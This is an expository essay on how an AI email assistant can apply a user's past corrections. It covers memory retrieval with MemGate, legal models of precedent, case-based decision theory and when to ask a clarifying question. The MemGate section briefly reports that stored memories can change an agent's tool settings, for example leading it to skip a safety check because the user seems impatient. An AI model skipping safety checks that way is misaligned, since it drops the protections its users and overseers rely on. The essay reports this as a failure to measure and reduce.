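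S(*q*, *v*) = (*q* · (*v* ⊙ *g*)) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*v* ⊙ *g*‖)

A number near 0 in the gate removes that part of the memory from the comparison, and a number near 1 leaves it unchanged. Suppose that in Maya's example the network had learned that the recipient matters little when an email contains bad news, and produced the gate (0.2, 1, 0.2, 1) for both corrections. Correction A's similarity to email 3 would fall from 0.87 to 0.67. Correction B's would stay at 0.71 because B has neither of the factors that the gate reduces, so B would rank first. The real network works with 384 unlabelled numbers and produces a separate gate for each pair of request and memory.

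Zhang and colleagues trained the network on 1,640 examples generated with help from GPT-4o-mini. Each contains a request, a memory that should influence the answer and a memory that shouldn't. Training raises the score of the relevant memory relative to the irrelevant one, and a penalty discourages the gate from removing parts of useful memories. They then added MemGate to several agents, including OpenClaw, a personal agent that can use tools. The table gives OpenClaw's results with GPT-4o-mini.

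| Measure | No memory | Ordinary search | With MemGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage (lower is better) | not applicable | 27.0% | 3.5% |
| Sycophancy (lower is better) | 25.0% | 33.5% | 31.5% |
| Tool settings changed inappropriately (lower is better) | 48.6% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| Failure to use a needed memory (lower is better) | not applicable | 14.3% | 6.7% |
| Score on LoCoMo, a test of long-term memory (higher is better) | not applicable | 38.9 | 40.8 |

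MemGate removed most of the leakage and also reduced failures to use needed memories, so it avoided the trade-off that Pulipaka and colleagues found with a threshold. It did little to reduce sycophancy, some of which occurs even without a memory. Memories can also change an agent's tool settings in unrelated tasks. For example, a memory that the user is impatient can lead an agent to skip a safety check. MemGate's effect on these changes varied by model. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, it lowered their rate from 77.1–91.4% across the agents with memory to 25.7–28.6%, close to the 22.9% without memory.

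MemGate can only rescore what the first search returns, so it wouldn't find the nut allergy if the search had missed it. It was also trained on general examples of misplaced memories, not on any particular user's. It could learn that medical details don't belong in a work email, but not that Maya cares more about bad news than about who is reading. To learn that, the network would need to train on her corrections, and she has given only two.

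Choosing *k*, the number of memories to return, also involves a trade-off. When Zhang and colleagues increased *k*, the agent at first did better on tests of useful memory, but high values let in more irrelevant or harmful memories. For email 3, the worst choice would be *k* = 1 with ordinary similarity, because the assistant would see only correction A and have no sign that anything was wrong. With *k* = 2, it would see that the two corrections conflict and could consider whether either one settles the case.

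## Deciding whether a past correction settles the new case

If the search returns both of Maya's corrections for email 3, the assistant must still decide whether either one determines how long the email should be. Courts face this kind of question whenever a lawyer cites an earlier judgment. The later court must either follow the judgment or distinguish it, which means declining to follow it because the new case differs in a way that matters. Legal theorists disagree about which part of a judgment binds later courts, and their answers lead to different decisions about Maya's emails.

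### Rule, result and reason

On the first account, the rule model, a precedent binds through the rule the earlier court laid down. For correction A, that rule would be "if the matter is routine, be brief". Larry Alexander and Emily Sherwin defend a strict version, in which a later court must apply the rule wherever it fits unless the court has authority to overrule it. A strict rule doesn't suit Maya. This one would make all three waiting emails brief, and correction B has already shown that it is wrong.

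Many theorists say later courts may narrow the rule instead. According to Joseph Raz, the court may only add restrictions, and the narrowed rule must still support the outcome of every earlier case that relied on the original. "Be brief on routine matters unless there is bad news" meets both conditions for correction A.

The result model ignores what the earlier court said and looks only at the facts and the outcome. A precedent binds a fortiori, when the new case is at least as strong for the same outcome as the old one. This means that the new case has every factor that supported the old outcome, and no opposing factor that the old case lacked. If pro(*X*) and con(*X*) are the factors for and against the outcome in the old case *X*, then *X* binds a new case *Y* when:

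pro(*X*) ⊆ pro(*Y*) and con(*Y*) ⊆ con(*X*)

Grant Lamond proposed the reason model, and John Horty gave it a mathematical form. In this model, a later court must respect the earlier court's judgment about which reasons outweighed which. When Maya said "this is routine, keep it short" about an update to a long-standing colleague, she showed that for her a routine matter outweighs a long-standing relationship, but not that it outweighs bad news, because that update contained none. Her correction therefore still supports a conclusion under the reason model, but a weaker one than under the rule model.

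### How Horty's model works

*Distinguishing and Reinterpreting in the Reason Model of Precedent* (Mullins, 2026) describes Horty's model, in which a case has three parts, ⟨*X*, *R*, *s*⟩. *X* is the set of all factors present, *s* is the outcome, and *R* is the reason, meaning the factors in *X* that the court relied on to reach *s*.

1. Each case ranks some reasons above others. Its reason *R* outranks every set of opposing factors that was present in *X*, and so does any larger set of factors for the same outcome that includes *R*.
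2. The ranking for the whole case base combines the rankings from all its cases.
3. The case base is inconsistent if it ranks one reason above another and also the other way round.
4. A court may decide a new case for an outcome, on the basis of a given reason, if adding that decision leaves the case base consistent.
5. The court must decide for an outcome if no permissible decision would reach the opposite one.

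In symbols, case *c* ranks reason *V* above reason *U* (written *U* <_c *V*) if *U* ⊆ con(*X*) and *R* ⊆ *V*.

In Mullins's example, a court has ruled that an airline could refuse to carry a passenger's pet crocodile because it was a safety or hygiene risk, even though it was on a leash or in a cage. A second passenger now wants to bring a dog that poses a similar risk. The court can't rule for this passenger just because the dog is on a leash, since it has already decided that the risk outweighed that reason. But the dog is also an assistance animal, which the crocodile wasn't, so the court may distinguish the earlier case on that ground.

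In Maya's case, the reason for correction A is "routine matter", which outranks "long-standing relationship". The reason for correction B is "bad news", which outranks "routine matter". The two corrections are consistent.

Software can work out what these rankings require by comparing the new case with each precedent, without trying every possible decision. Prakken proves in *A Formal Analysis of some Factor- and Precedent-based Accounts of Precedential Constraint* that a consistent case base requires an outcome exactly when some precedent with that outcome has no relevant differences from the new case. A relevant difference is either a factor in the precedent's reason that the new case lacks, or an opposing factor in the new case that the precedent lacks. The test is the same in the result model, except that every factor supporting the precedent's outcome counts as part of its reason.

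| Email | Relevant differences from A (brief) | Relevant differences from B (full) | Result model | Reason model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email 1 | recipient not internal (result model only) | no bad news | open | brief |
| Email 2 | bad news; recipient not internal (result model only) | none | full | full |
| Email 3 | bad news | internal recipient | open | open |

Under the result model, correction A doesn't settle email 1, because email 1 goes to a supplier and so lacks one of the factors that supported brevity in correction A. Under the reason model, the recipient is irrelevant because Maya's reason was that the matter was routine. The only factor in favour of a full email is the long-standing relationship, which that reason outweighed in correction A, so under this model email 1 should be brief.

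If the software had stored the shortened draft without Maya's remark, correction A would not have applied to the supplier. A recorded reason can extend a precedent to situations that the facts and outcome alone don't settle. A reason with fewer factors applies to more situations. If Maya had instead said "this is routine and he's on my team", email 1 would be open under both models.

Correction B settles email 2 under both models. Bad news was the only factor for a full email in correction B, so it makes no difference whether the software uses her reason or all the supporting factors. Email 2 has the same bad news, and the long-standing relationship is another factor for a full email.

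Neither correction settles email 3, but they rule out some reasons for deciding it. The assistant can't make the email brief just because the matter is routine, since correction B shows that bad news outweighs that. A brief email would have to be justified at least partly by the internal recipient. The long-standing relationship isn't enough to justify a full email either, so a full version would have to be justified by the bad news. The corrections don't show whether an internal recipient, alone or together with a routine matter, outweighs bad news for Maya.

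A similarity score only places correction A closer to email 3, without identifying this question. Counting relevant differences wouldn't help either, as there is one on each side. Prakken proves more generally that if two precedents with opposite outcomes both differ from the new case, neither set of differences contains the other. An assistant therefore can't reject one precedent for having all the differences of the other and more.

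### Arguing about an open case

Two older programs, HYPO and CATO, were designed for cases like this. Edwina Rissland and Kevin Ashley described HYPO in 1987, and Vincent Aleven and Ashley followed with CATO in the 1990s. Prakken explains that both programs generate the kind of debate good lawyers might have about a US trade secrets claim, but don't compute who should win.

CATO describes cases by factors much like Maya's. *Where Do Legal Factors Live in LLMs?* (2026) places these factors between the raw facts and the final legal question. Their definitions have to be precise, because one factor is whether someone could have worked out the secret by taking the product apart, and another is whether the defendant actually did so. Maya's assistant needs to define "bad news" with similar care, since a cancelled meeting is usually bad news for someone who was counting on it but may please a colleague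 with a full calendar.

In CATO, the two sides can make three kinds of move:

1. A side can cite a precedent that had the outcome it wants and shares at least one factor favouring that side with the new case.
2. The other side can distinguish that precedent. It can point to a factor in its own favour that is present only in the new case, or to a factor that supported the old outcome and is missing from the new case.
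3. The other side can also cite a counterexample, which is a precedent with the opposite outcome.

HYPO works similarly but uses dimensions, which are features that come in degrees, such as the number of people the plaintiff had told the secret to.

In an example from Prakken, the defendant in one earlier case had obtained a secret by deception, and the plaintiff had taken security measures. The plaintiff won, even though the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had told outsiders about it. In another earlier case, the defendant had bribed an employee but won because the information was available elsewhere and the plaintiff had disclosed it. A new case involves bribery, security measures, disclosure to outsiders and a product that others can reverse-engineer.

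Neither precedent settles the dispute. The plaintiff cites the first case because it also involved security measures. The defendant replies that nobody was deceived this time and that the product can be reverse-engineered. The defendant then cites the second case because it also involved disclosure. The plaintiff answers that the second case involved no security measures and that the information was available elsewhere, which is not among the facts in the new case.

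Correction A is a reason to keep email 3 brief. But correction A involved no bad news, and in correction B Maya wanted a full email even though the matter was routine. Correction B, though, concerned a customer, not a colleague. An LLM could write out these arguments before it decides, which would at least bring up the bad news that a search for the nearest case misses.

Factor lists also let researchers check how well an LLM distinguishes precedents. *Thinking Longer, Not Always Smarter* (2025), a paper on LLMs' legal reasoning, represents each case as a set of factors and an outcome, which is unknown for the current case. Given two such lists, ordinary code can find the relevant differences and compare them with the model's answer. Maya's assistant has a harder task because it must first find the factors in an email and a few words of feedback.

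### Can a court always escape a precedent?

One objection to distinguishing a precedent is that the court is changing the rule, or even overruling it without admitting it. If the court can add an exception whenever it finds some difference, the old rule hardly constrained it.

Horty's model addresses this by limiting which differences count. The assistant can't distinguish correction A from email 1 by pointing to the long-standing relationship, because that reason was already present in correction A and was outweighed. Mullins notes that distinguishing a precedent keeps all existing rankings and adds new ones. If Maya wants a full version of email 3 because of the bad news, the assistant learns that bad news outweighs an internal recipient and a routine matter together. It still ranks a routine matter above a long-standing relationship.

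The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because Horty has shown that his model permits the same decisions as the view that courts may narrow earlier rules under Raz's two conditions. Only the strict rule model, in which courts can't make exceptions, gives different answers. Under that model, Maya would have to think of every exception when she makes a correction, which a user in the middle of a task is unlikely to do.

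A second way to escape a precedent is to reinterpret it. Courts sometimes treat an earlier decision as if it had depended on more facts than the earlier judges mentioned. For example, English law once held workers, not their employer, liable for injuries they caused to fellow employees. According to Mullins, the House of Lords avoided this rule by reading the earlier cases as applying only to employees engaged in the same activity.

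An assistant could do this to correction A. Because the recipient happened to be a colleague, the assistant could decide that Maya's real reason was "routine and internal". Correction A would then no longer settle email 1. Mullins proves that if courts may reinterpret precedents in this way without limit, the reason model collapses into the result model. Courts can expand every reason to include all the factors that supported the outcome, so the earlier court's wording no longer matters.

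Mullins gives two replies. First, reinterpretation takes something away from what the earlier court decided, so it is a limited form of overruling and only a court with the power to overrule should do it. Second, reinterpretation becomes harder to defend as courts apply the same reason in more cases. Suppose Maya had also shortened a routine email to another supplier and again said "this is routine". "Routine and internal" can't have been the reason in both cases, because the second recipient wasn't internal. Mullins sees this as a matter of whether a court can justify its reading coherently, and doesn't think it strictly rules out selective reinterpretation.

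The first reply works less well for an assistant. Maya didn't choose her words as carefully as a judge would, and she may well have been thinking only of colleagues. Even in law, according to Lamond, courts rarely state the binding reason explicitly, and later courts have to construct it from the substance of the decision. The assistant therefore can't rule out the narrower reading just because Maya didn't state it. The second reply does apply to an assistant, because a similar correction about a different kind of recipient would be evidence against the narrower reading.

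### Factors that come in degrees

Another collapse occurs when factors are a matter of degree. Suppose the software records how distant the recipient is from Maya, on a scale from teammate to stranger, and greater distance favours a full email. The supplier in email 1 is more distant than the colleague in correction A. "The recipient is at least as distant as a supplier" is then a reason for a full email that didn't apply there, so the assistant may distinguish correction A.

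The same argument works on any scale. If the case for brevity is even slightly weaker in some respect for the new email, that difference is a new reason to write a full email. Correction A then settles only emails for which the case for brevity is at least as strong in every respect, which is the same condition the result model imposes. Horty discovered this equivalence when he extended his own model, and later refined the ranking of reasons to keep the two models distinct.

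Prakken points out a more practical difficulty. People often can't say at what point on a scale a feature starts to favour one side. He proposes a model that requires only the direction of change that favours each outcome. Maya's assistant would need a rule that greater distance favours a full email, but not a threshold for how distant a recipient must be before distance counts.

A similar problem arises without scales. The supplier in email 1 is not internal, and the assistant could treat this as a separate factor, "external recipient", that favours a full email. Email 1 would then contain a reason that was absent from correction A, so correction A wouldn't settle it even under the reason model. But the absence of a factor doesn't always help the other side. Bribing an employee counts against a defendant in a trade secrets case, as Mullins notes, but not having bribed anyone doesn't count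 in the defendant's favour. And an assistant that can't tell whether a recipient is internal shouldn't conclude that they are external. Horty suggests deciding for each factor whether its absence should count.

### Who chooses the factors

The answer for email 1 thus depends on how someone describes the situation. Even the answer for email 2, which looks the easiest of the three, relies on the assumption that a long-standing relationship favours a full email. If Maya thinks that old business partners can handle a two-line cancellation, the relationship favours brevity, and correction B no longer settles email 2. Judges and scholars have argued for decades about which facts help which side in trade secrets law, but nobody has done that for Maya's emails.

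Legal scholars have raised the same problem about analogy in general, that it can't by itself show which resemblances matter. Cass Sunstein, whom Caputo discusses in *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), defends analogy as the core of legal reasoning. He accepts this point, which is much like Goodman's about similarity, but argues that general theories are too inflexible to do better. He would prioritize judgments about particular cases, along with modest principles that fit them, and test both for coherence as more cases come in. In later work, he concedes that this doesn't fully solve the problem and that some theory is needed.

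According to Sunstein, one advantage of analogy is that people can agree about a case without agreeing on the underlying principles. He calls this an incompletely theorized agreement. Suppose Maya shares her assistant with a colleague. Both want a full email when an order is cancelled, Maya because it is polite and her colleague because it prevents complaints. The assistant can store this preference as a precedent without deciding whose reason is right.

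However, if Maya and her colleague agree without sharing a reason, the assistant has only the facts and the outcome to go on, so the precedent applies only as far as the result model allows. Maya's reason might cover a friendly supplier who would never complain, while her colleague's might not.

Feng and colleagues asked 20 legal experts to identify the relevant features. In six workshops, the experts discussed 33 questions that people might ask an AI system about legal problems. For a question about a mobile game company's legal strategy, they wanted to know, among other things, where the company operates and whether any users are minors. GPT-4 then wrote new versions of the question that varied one such feature at a time. Finally, members of the public would judge which kinds of response were appropriate for each version, from refusing to answer to giving specific legal information. Feng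 and colleagues were proposing a way to build a collection of precedents, so their work provides no evidence of how well a model would follow them.

Caputo, who began working with this research group after writing the essay, objects that the procedure explores only the differences that the experts already consider important. If they overlook something, no version of the question will test it, and groups not represented among the experts have no say. He suggests that the public instead choose principles such as fairness, and that an LLM generate cases in which people judge whether a principle applies. If people who started from different principles chose the same answer, the system would have found one of Sunstein's agreements.

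The objection is easier to answer for an individual user because there is only one person to consult. An LLM could take correction A and change one detail at a time, for example by making the recipient a supplier or the matter urgent. Maya's reactions would show which details matter and in which direction. But the LLM would still have to think of which details to change, and Maya would soon tire of judging hypothetical emails.

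### When past corrections conflict

Suppose Maya later lengthens a short routine update to another long-standing colleague and says "we've known each other for years". This correction, C, has the same factors as correction A but the opposite outcome. It ranks a long-standing relationship above a routine matter, which makes the case base inconsistent.

Horty's original test permits only decisions that leave the case base consistent, so it permits none once the case base contains a contradiction. In *Precedential Constraint Derived from Inconsistent Case Bases*, Canavotto works out an alternative that Horty had suggested, in which a decision must not add any new inconsistency.

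Under this test, email 2 must still be full. Making it brief because the matter is routine would create a new contradiction with correction B. For email 1, the assistant may now choose either version. A brief email agrees with correction A and a full one agrees with correction C, and those corrections already conflict. Their conflict therefore affects only the emails that depend on it.

Canavotto proves that, however inconsistent the precedents are, at least one decision is permissible in every new case, and opposite outcomes are never both required. With 20 factors, there are more than a million pairs of opposing reasons, so checking each pair for a contradiction would be slow. Canavotto's shortcut instead compares the new decision with the stored cases, which takes at most 150 comparisons if there are 50 corrections on each side.

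This is a sensible way for a court to handle disagreements among earlier judges. But Maya gave both corrections herself, so the conflict probably has an explanation that the assistant should look for. The software may have missed a factor, such as the second colleague being about to retire. Maya may also have changed her mind, in which case the assistant should replace the older correction rather than treat A and C as equals.

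### Testing precedents against written rules

Chen and Zhang (2025), in *Case Law Grounding*, tested whether precedents help people and LLMs make decisions that match a group's standards. One task was to decide whether to keep or remove a comment in one of three Reddit communities. The other was to rate the toxicity of a social media post from 1 to 5 by the standards of one of two groups of raters. The researchers recruited 35 people from the Reddit communities and 60 from a survey platform.

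Their method has three steps:

1. The software uses embeddings to find the 15 past cases most similar to the new one.
2. A person or an LLM marks each of them as a precedent or as not applicable. The second option corresponds to distinguishing it.
3. The software derives the decision from the outcomes of the selected precedents, whatever the person or LLM would have decided otherwise.

The table shows how many percentage points more accurate people and LLMs were with precedents than with written guidelines, measured against the group's actual decisions.

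| Group whose decisions were the standard | People | LLM |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who had seen toxic content but had not been targets | +16.7 | +23.6 |
| Raters who had been targets of toxic content | +19.1 | +20.8 |
| Reddit community on the coronavirus | +23.3 | +23.9 |
| Reddit community on games | +16.0 | +32.9 |
| Reddit community "AmItheAsshole" | +3.3 (not significant) | +10.6 (not significant) |

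In the last community, users describe a conflict and ask others who was in the wrong. Chen and Zhang suggest that its moderators are unusually lenient in ambiguous cases, which may leave less for precedents to clarify. They didn't test this explanation.

After reviewing the precedents, the human participants also gave their own final decisions, which didn't have to follow the precedents they had selected. In the four groups where binding precedents had helped, these free decisions were not significantly more accurate than decisions based on guidelines. In "AmItheAsshole", where binding precedents had not helped, free decisions were 20 points more accurate than those based on guidelines. So for most groups, seeing relevant examples wasn't clearly enough to improve accuracy, and the gains appeared when the selected precedents determined the outcome. But with so few participants, the lack of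 a significant difference doesn't prove that there was no effect.

This suggests that an assistant could first decide which corrections apply and then follow them, instead of reading the corrections as examples and forming its own view of the email. Vahdat and Vaezipoor's finding that models sometimes overrode a rule when they were given its justification also supports this approach. But Chen and Zhang didn't try non-binding precedents with LLMs, because the full set of precedents was too long for the models they used. Current models could easily read 15 comments at once, so the comparison would now be simple to run.

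The results also show that an LLM can sort precedents well enough to be useful, but they don't measure how well it distinguishes them. The accuracy of the final decision also depended on the search. With only one or three retrieved cases, accuracy was unpredictable, and the number needed before it levelled off varied from about three to ten or more. Every group had many past decisions, whereas an assistant may have only a handful of corrections from its user.

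### How a user differs from a court

Chen and Zhang's experiment resembled a court in that someone had to apply the standards of a whole group. Caputo quotes the legal scholar Patrick Atiyah, who says that a system of precedent sometimes makes judges follow decisions they disagree with. It makes sense to accept this in law because people make plans that rely on earlier judgments, courts should treat similar cases alike, and many judges with different values have to produce one body of law.

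These reasons hardly apply to Maya. Nobody signed a contract relying on her preference for short updates, and it isn't unfair to one colleague if the next gets a longer email. She can also reverse any correction at any time without giving a reason. Like a lower court, the assistant should follow her corrections even if it would have written the email differently. But it should defer to what she wants now, and a past correction matters mainly as evidence of that.

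In Horty's reason model, a precedent either settles a case or doesn't, even though the evidence for its scope comes in degrees. The earlier calculation left two possible scopes for correction A, and only "routine emails without bad news" covers email 1. If Maya's stated reason favours that scope by three to one, in line with the invented figures used earlier, it has a probability of 46% under strong sampling and 75% under weak sampling. The reason model treats email 1 as settled, but on these figures an assistant that did the same would be wrong at least a quarter of the time.

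If Maya made correction A three times with the same facts and the same reason, Horty's model would rank the reasons the same way as after one correction. But three corrections are stronger evidence of her preference than one, because they make it less likely that the first was a passing mood. A correction's age can also affect how strong it is as evidence, whereas an old judgment normally binds a court until another court or the legislature changes the law.

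Some of the legal reasons for following precedent also apply when other people depend on the assistant. If it answers a company's customers, one customer may fairly complain about getting a worse explanation than another. A team may also come to rely on its cancellation notices including a new date. Consistency has a value of its own here, so the assistant should be slower to depart from a precedent than it would be if it worked only for Maya.

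Much of the legal method is still useful for a single user, even without its binding force. Listing relevant differences shows the assistant why a past correction might not apply. A fortiori reasoning gives a strong default, as long as the assistant has all the factors and is right about which outcome each one favours. Ranking reasons also shows exactly what a new correction would add, which helps in cases like email 3.

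Suppose Maya says that email 3 should be full because it contains bad news. Bad news then outranks every combination of listed factors that favours brevity, so her answer settles every later email that contains bad news. If she instead says "keep it short, he's on my team", the assistant will record the internal recipient as her reason. Under the reason model, this reason outranks bad news and a long-standing relationship together. Every later email to a colleague should then be brief, including one that tells someone they have lost their job, even though Maya was only thinking of a cancelled meeting. The assistant could limit the damage by recording "routine and internal" as the reason, but it would then be adding a condition that she never stated.

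## Choosing whether to act, adapt or ask

Neither of Maya's corrections settles how to write email 3. The assistant can follow one of them as it stands, adapt an old email to the new situation, or ask her.

### Adapting an old email

An old solution rarely fits a new problem exactly. Suppose the email Maya wanted in correction B told the customer that the order was canceled, explained that the factory had run out of a part, apologized, and described how to get a refund. Case-based systems have several ways to adapt a solution like this to email 3.

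Substitution replaces individual details and leaves the rest unchanged. The colleague replaces the customer, the meeting replaces the order, and the real reason for the cancellation replaces the missing part. This is quick, but it leaves in the paragraph about refunds, which makes no sense for a meeting.

The assistant could also restructure the email by deleting the refund paragraph, adding a new date and merging the apology into the explanation. To do this well, it has to know what each part of the old email was for.

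The most ambitious method is to replay the reasoning behind the old email with new facts. In correction B, the reasoning may have been that the customer was counting on the order, so the email had to break the news, give the reason and say what would happen next. For email 3, the same reasoning gives something like "Tuesday's meeting is off because the client has postponed. Sorry for the late notice. Can you do Thursday at ten?" Aamodt and Plaza distinguish replay from methods that transform the old solution. Replay works only if the case records how the old solution came about.

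The replayed email is short without being curt, so Maya might like it whether she would have asked for "brief" or "full". Adaptation can sometimes remove the need to choose between two corrections. But Maya never gave the reasoning that the assistant replayed. She said only "don't be curt with bad news", and an LLM can produce a plausible explanation for almost any email. If the explanation is wrong, it will affect every email the assistant derives from it.

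### Adding up past results

If the assistant does have to choose between the two styles, it could score each one by how well it worked before. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1995), in *Case-Based Decision Theory*, proposed that people who face uncertainty decide partly in this way. In their theory, the value of an act *a* in a new situation *x* is:

U(*a*) = sum of S(*x*, *c*) × *u*(*c*) over the stored cases *c* in which someone chose *a*

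S(*x*, *c*) is the similarity score, as before, and *u*(*c*) is how good the result was. Suppose approval counts as +1 and rejection as −1. In correction A, Maya rejected a full email and wanted a brief one. In correction B, she rejected a brief email and wanted a full one. The equal-weight similarity scores for email 3 give the following score for each style.

| Style | From correction A (similarity 0.75) | From correction B (similarity 0.50) | Total |
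|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | +0.75 | −0.50 | 0.25 |
| Full | −0.75 | +0.50 | −0.25 |

The brief email wins narrowly. The precedent analysis did not settle email 3, but the sum produces a winner whenever one correction is even slightly more similar than the other. If bad news has three times the weight of the other factors, the similarity scores become 0.50 and 0.67, and the full email wins by 0.17 to −0.17. So the assistant should treat a narrow win as a weak default at most.

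In the theory, zero is the aspiration level, a result that leaves the person neither happy nor sad, and an act that nobody has tried scores zero by default. The calculation above raised the scores by counting the versions Maya asked for as well as the ones the assistant sent. If only the assistant's own drafts count, all of them were rejected, so brief scores −0.50 and full scores −0.75. A medium-length email, which the assistant has never tried, scores 0, higher than either.

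Trying something new after two failures is sensible, but an email in verse would score 0 like any other untried email. In *Act similarity in case-based decision theory* (1997), Gilboa and Schmeidler call the zero default implausible for new acts and also count the results of similar acts. If a medium-length email is half similar to each of the others, it scores 0.5 × (−0.50) + 0.5 × (−0.75) = −0.625, between their scores. The email in verse still scores close to 0, because it barely resembles anything the assistant has tried. An assistant that used this theory would need common sense from outside it to rule out such options.

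The scores also aren't probabilities. Gilboa and Schmeidler (1992) note in an earlier version of their paper that the theory doesn't start from probabilities. The assistant therefore can't tell from a score of 0.25 how likely it is to be wrong, which it needs to know to decide whether to ask.

### When a question is worth the interruption

Let *p* be the probability that a correction applies to the new situation, *L* the cost of a wrong action and *a* the cost of a question. If the assistant follows the correction, mistakes cost it (1 − *p*) × *L* on average. If it asks and gets a correct answer, it pays only *a*. So it should act without asking when:

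(1 − *p*) × *L* < *a*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *a*/*L*

Suppose a question costs Maya half a minute.

| What happens after a mistake | Cost of the mistake | Act without asking if *p* is above |
|---|---|---|
| Maya sees the draft and has the assistant rewrite it | 1 minute | 0.5 |
| The email has gone out, and she writes a follow-up | 5 minutes | 0.9 |
| The email offends a customer, and she spends a day repairing the damage | 500 minutes | 0.999 |

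Say the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that Maya wants a full version of email 3. If she reviews every draft, it should write the full version, since she would lose only 0.4 minutes to mistakes on average. If it sends emails by itself, she would lose 2 minutes on average, so it should ask, even though it is no more uncertain about what she wants.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form of this rule. Its agent assigns probabilities to the things the user might want and works out the expected value of its best action, V(now). For each question the agent could ask, an LLM predicts the possible answers, and the agent works out the expected value of its best action after each one. The average of these values is V(after). The agent asks the question with the highest V(after) − V(now) − *a*, if this is positive. If the user could want only two things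 and always answers correctly, V(now) is −(1 − *p*) × *L* and V(after) is 0, which gives the simple rule again.

This is why a fixed confidence threshold such as 90% works badly. The right threshold is 1 − *a*/*L*, which changes with the stakes and the penalty for asking a question. In one test, Dong and colleagues mixed an animal guessing game, where a correct answer was worth 1 point, with medical diagnoses worth 10. Across all tasks and question penalties, their method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

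Answers can also be wrong, because the user misreads the question or replies in a hurry. *CAPTURE* (2026) treats asking as a third action with a fixed penalty and an answer that may be mistaken. If 5% of answers are wrong and the assistant follows them blindly, the expected loss from asking about a 500-minute mistake is 0.5 + 0.05 × 500 = 25.5 minutes. The value of *p* above which it should act without asking then drops from 0.999 to 0.949. *CAPTURE* also notes that an agent can do better by combining the answer with what it already knows.

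Some questions take more work to answer than others. In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) count a question as low-effort if it concerns something the user already had in mind, and as high-effort if the user would have to do extra work, such as reading code. They trained an agent with small penalties for questions the simulated user couldn't answer and larger ones for high-effort questions. On software tasks with vague instructions, the share of sessions that took little effort from the user rose from 43.7% to 75.6%. With training on task success alone, the share was 42.5%. Some simulated users wanted no questions, or questions only at the start. If Maya says "stop asking me about this", her assistant should store that as a correction too, since it shows that *a* is higher than the assistant thought.

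*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites research on human work that found the effect of an interruption depends on when it comes. A question about email 3 probably disrupts Maya less just after she requests the email than an hour later, when she is busy with something else.

An answer may also help with later emails. Suppose Maya will cancel ten meetings this year and each wrong email wastes five minutes. If she would correct the first wrong email anyway, asking now prevents only one mistake. But if she wouldn't notice, asking could prevent all ten, and the assistant should ask unless *p* is above 0.99.

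### How sure the assistant is

All of this depends on *p*. The assistant could estimate it from a list of possible scopes, but for email 1 these estimates ranged from 46% to 75% depending on how the correction came about. It is simpler to have the LLM output a confidence level with each decision. These levels are calibrated if they match how often the LLM is right, for example if 90% of the decisions it makes with 90% confidence are correct.

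In *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The agents' stated confidence did not consistently beat a baseline that used only the step number. Averaging over whole tasks also hid overconfidence that appeared only in later steps.

Good calibration matters most when mistakes have serious consequences. Over 100 decisions, a model that is right 99% of the time is hard to tell from one that is right 99.9% of the time. But if each mistake wastes 500 minutes, the first model wastes an average of five minutes per decision and the second half a minute.

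Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, presented an early way to decide when to ask without trusting the model's confidence. Their system, KnowNo, uses a statistical method called conformal prediction:

1. An LLM proposes four possible next steps for the robot, and the software adds "an option not listed here".
2. The LLM gives each option a probability.
3. Before using the robot, the developers collect *N* situations in which they know the right option. For each one, they compute 1 minus the probability that the LLM gave to the right option, so a high score means the LLM did badly.
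4. They sort these scores from low to high and take the one at position (*N* + 1)(1 − ε), rounded up, as the cutoff *q*. Here ε is the error rate they are willing to accept.
5. In a new situation, the robot keeps every option with a probability of at least 1 − *q*. If only one is left, it acts. Otherwise it asks a person to choose.

Suppose that, under this procedure, Maya's assistant kept every option to which the LLM gave a probability of at least 30%. If the LLM gave "full" 95% for email 2, only that option would remain, and the assistant would write the email in the full style. If the LLM gave "brief" 55% and "full" 40% for email 3, both would remain and the assistant would ask Maya.

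The options the robot keeps include the right one in at least 1 − ε of new situations, as long as these come from the same distribution as the *N* known ones. This holds however poor the LLM's probabilities are, because a worse model leads to a looser cutoff, so the robot asks more questions. In a kitchen test, a robot using GPT-3.5 needed help in 86% of cases to reach about the same success rate as one using Google's PaLM 2-L, which needed help in 67%.

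In another experiment, a robot arm sorted food according to a person's preferences, only some of which were available to the LLM. Ren and colleagues set a target success rate of 75%, and the robot completed 74% of tasks correctly, compared with 38% without help. It asked for help at 58% of steps, while a method without KnowNo's calibration asked at 72% for similar success. KnowNo still asked at least once in 92% of trials, which many users would find tiresome.

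The guarantee is hard to transfer to one person's corrections. Ren and colleagues used 400 labelled situations, but Maya has given only two corrections. With *N* = 2, the formula can't guarantee a success rate above two thirds unless the assistant keeps every option and always asks. Guaranteeing 99.9% takes at least 999 situations. Corrections also aren't a random sample, since they come only from emails the assistant got wrong. A developer could use situations from many other users, but then the guarantee would hold on average across users and not necessarily for Maya.

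### Asking first or learning afterwards

KnowNo also ignores the possibility that the user will correct a mistake without being asked. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, include this in a system called REVOIR. An LLM writes several guesses about what the user wants and scores how well each fits the conversation. REVOIR then compares two values:

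V(ask) = expected result of acting after the answer − cost of the question and the answer

V(act) = expected result of acting now + expected result of acting again after a correction − cost of acting and of the correction

The assistant asks only if V(ask), the value of asking, is higher than the value of going ahead without asking. If Maya reviews drafts before they are sent, her correction tells the assistant about as much as her answer would, so asking first often gains nothing. If the assistant sends the email at once, her correction comes too late to fix it.

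Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested REVOIR on ambiguous factual questions. When the simulated user could correct a wrong answer, REVOIR relied on these corrections and needed fewer questions and corrections in total than every other method compared. When no correction was possible, two alternatives that asked questions to reduce uncertainty got about as many answers right as REVOIR, but with GPT-5.4-mini they asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

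In another benchmark, an agent cooks for a user with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Given examples of other users in its input, REVOIR satisfied 56.0% of new users' preferences. A model specially trained to ask questions satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. Longer reasoning was no substitute for weighing whether a question was worth asking. Ordinary agents tended to ask less when they reasoned for longer, apparently because they spent the effort on improving their answer instead of checking whether they had understood the request.

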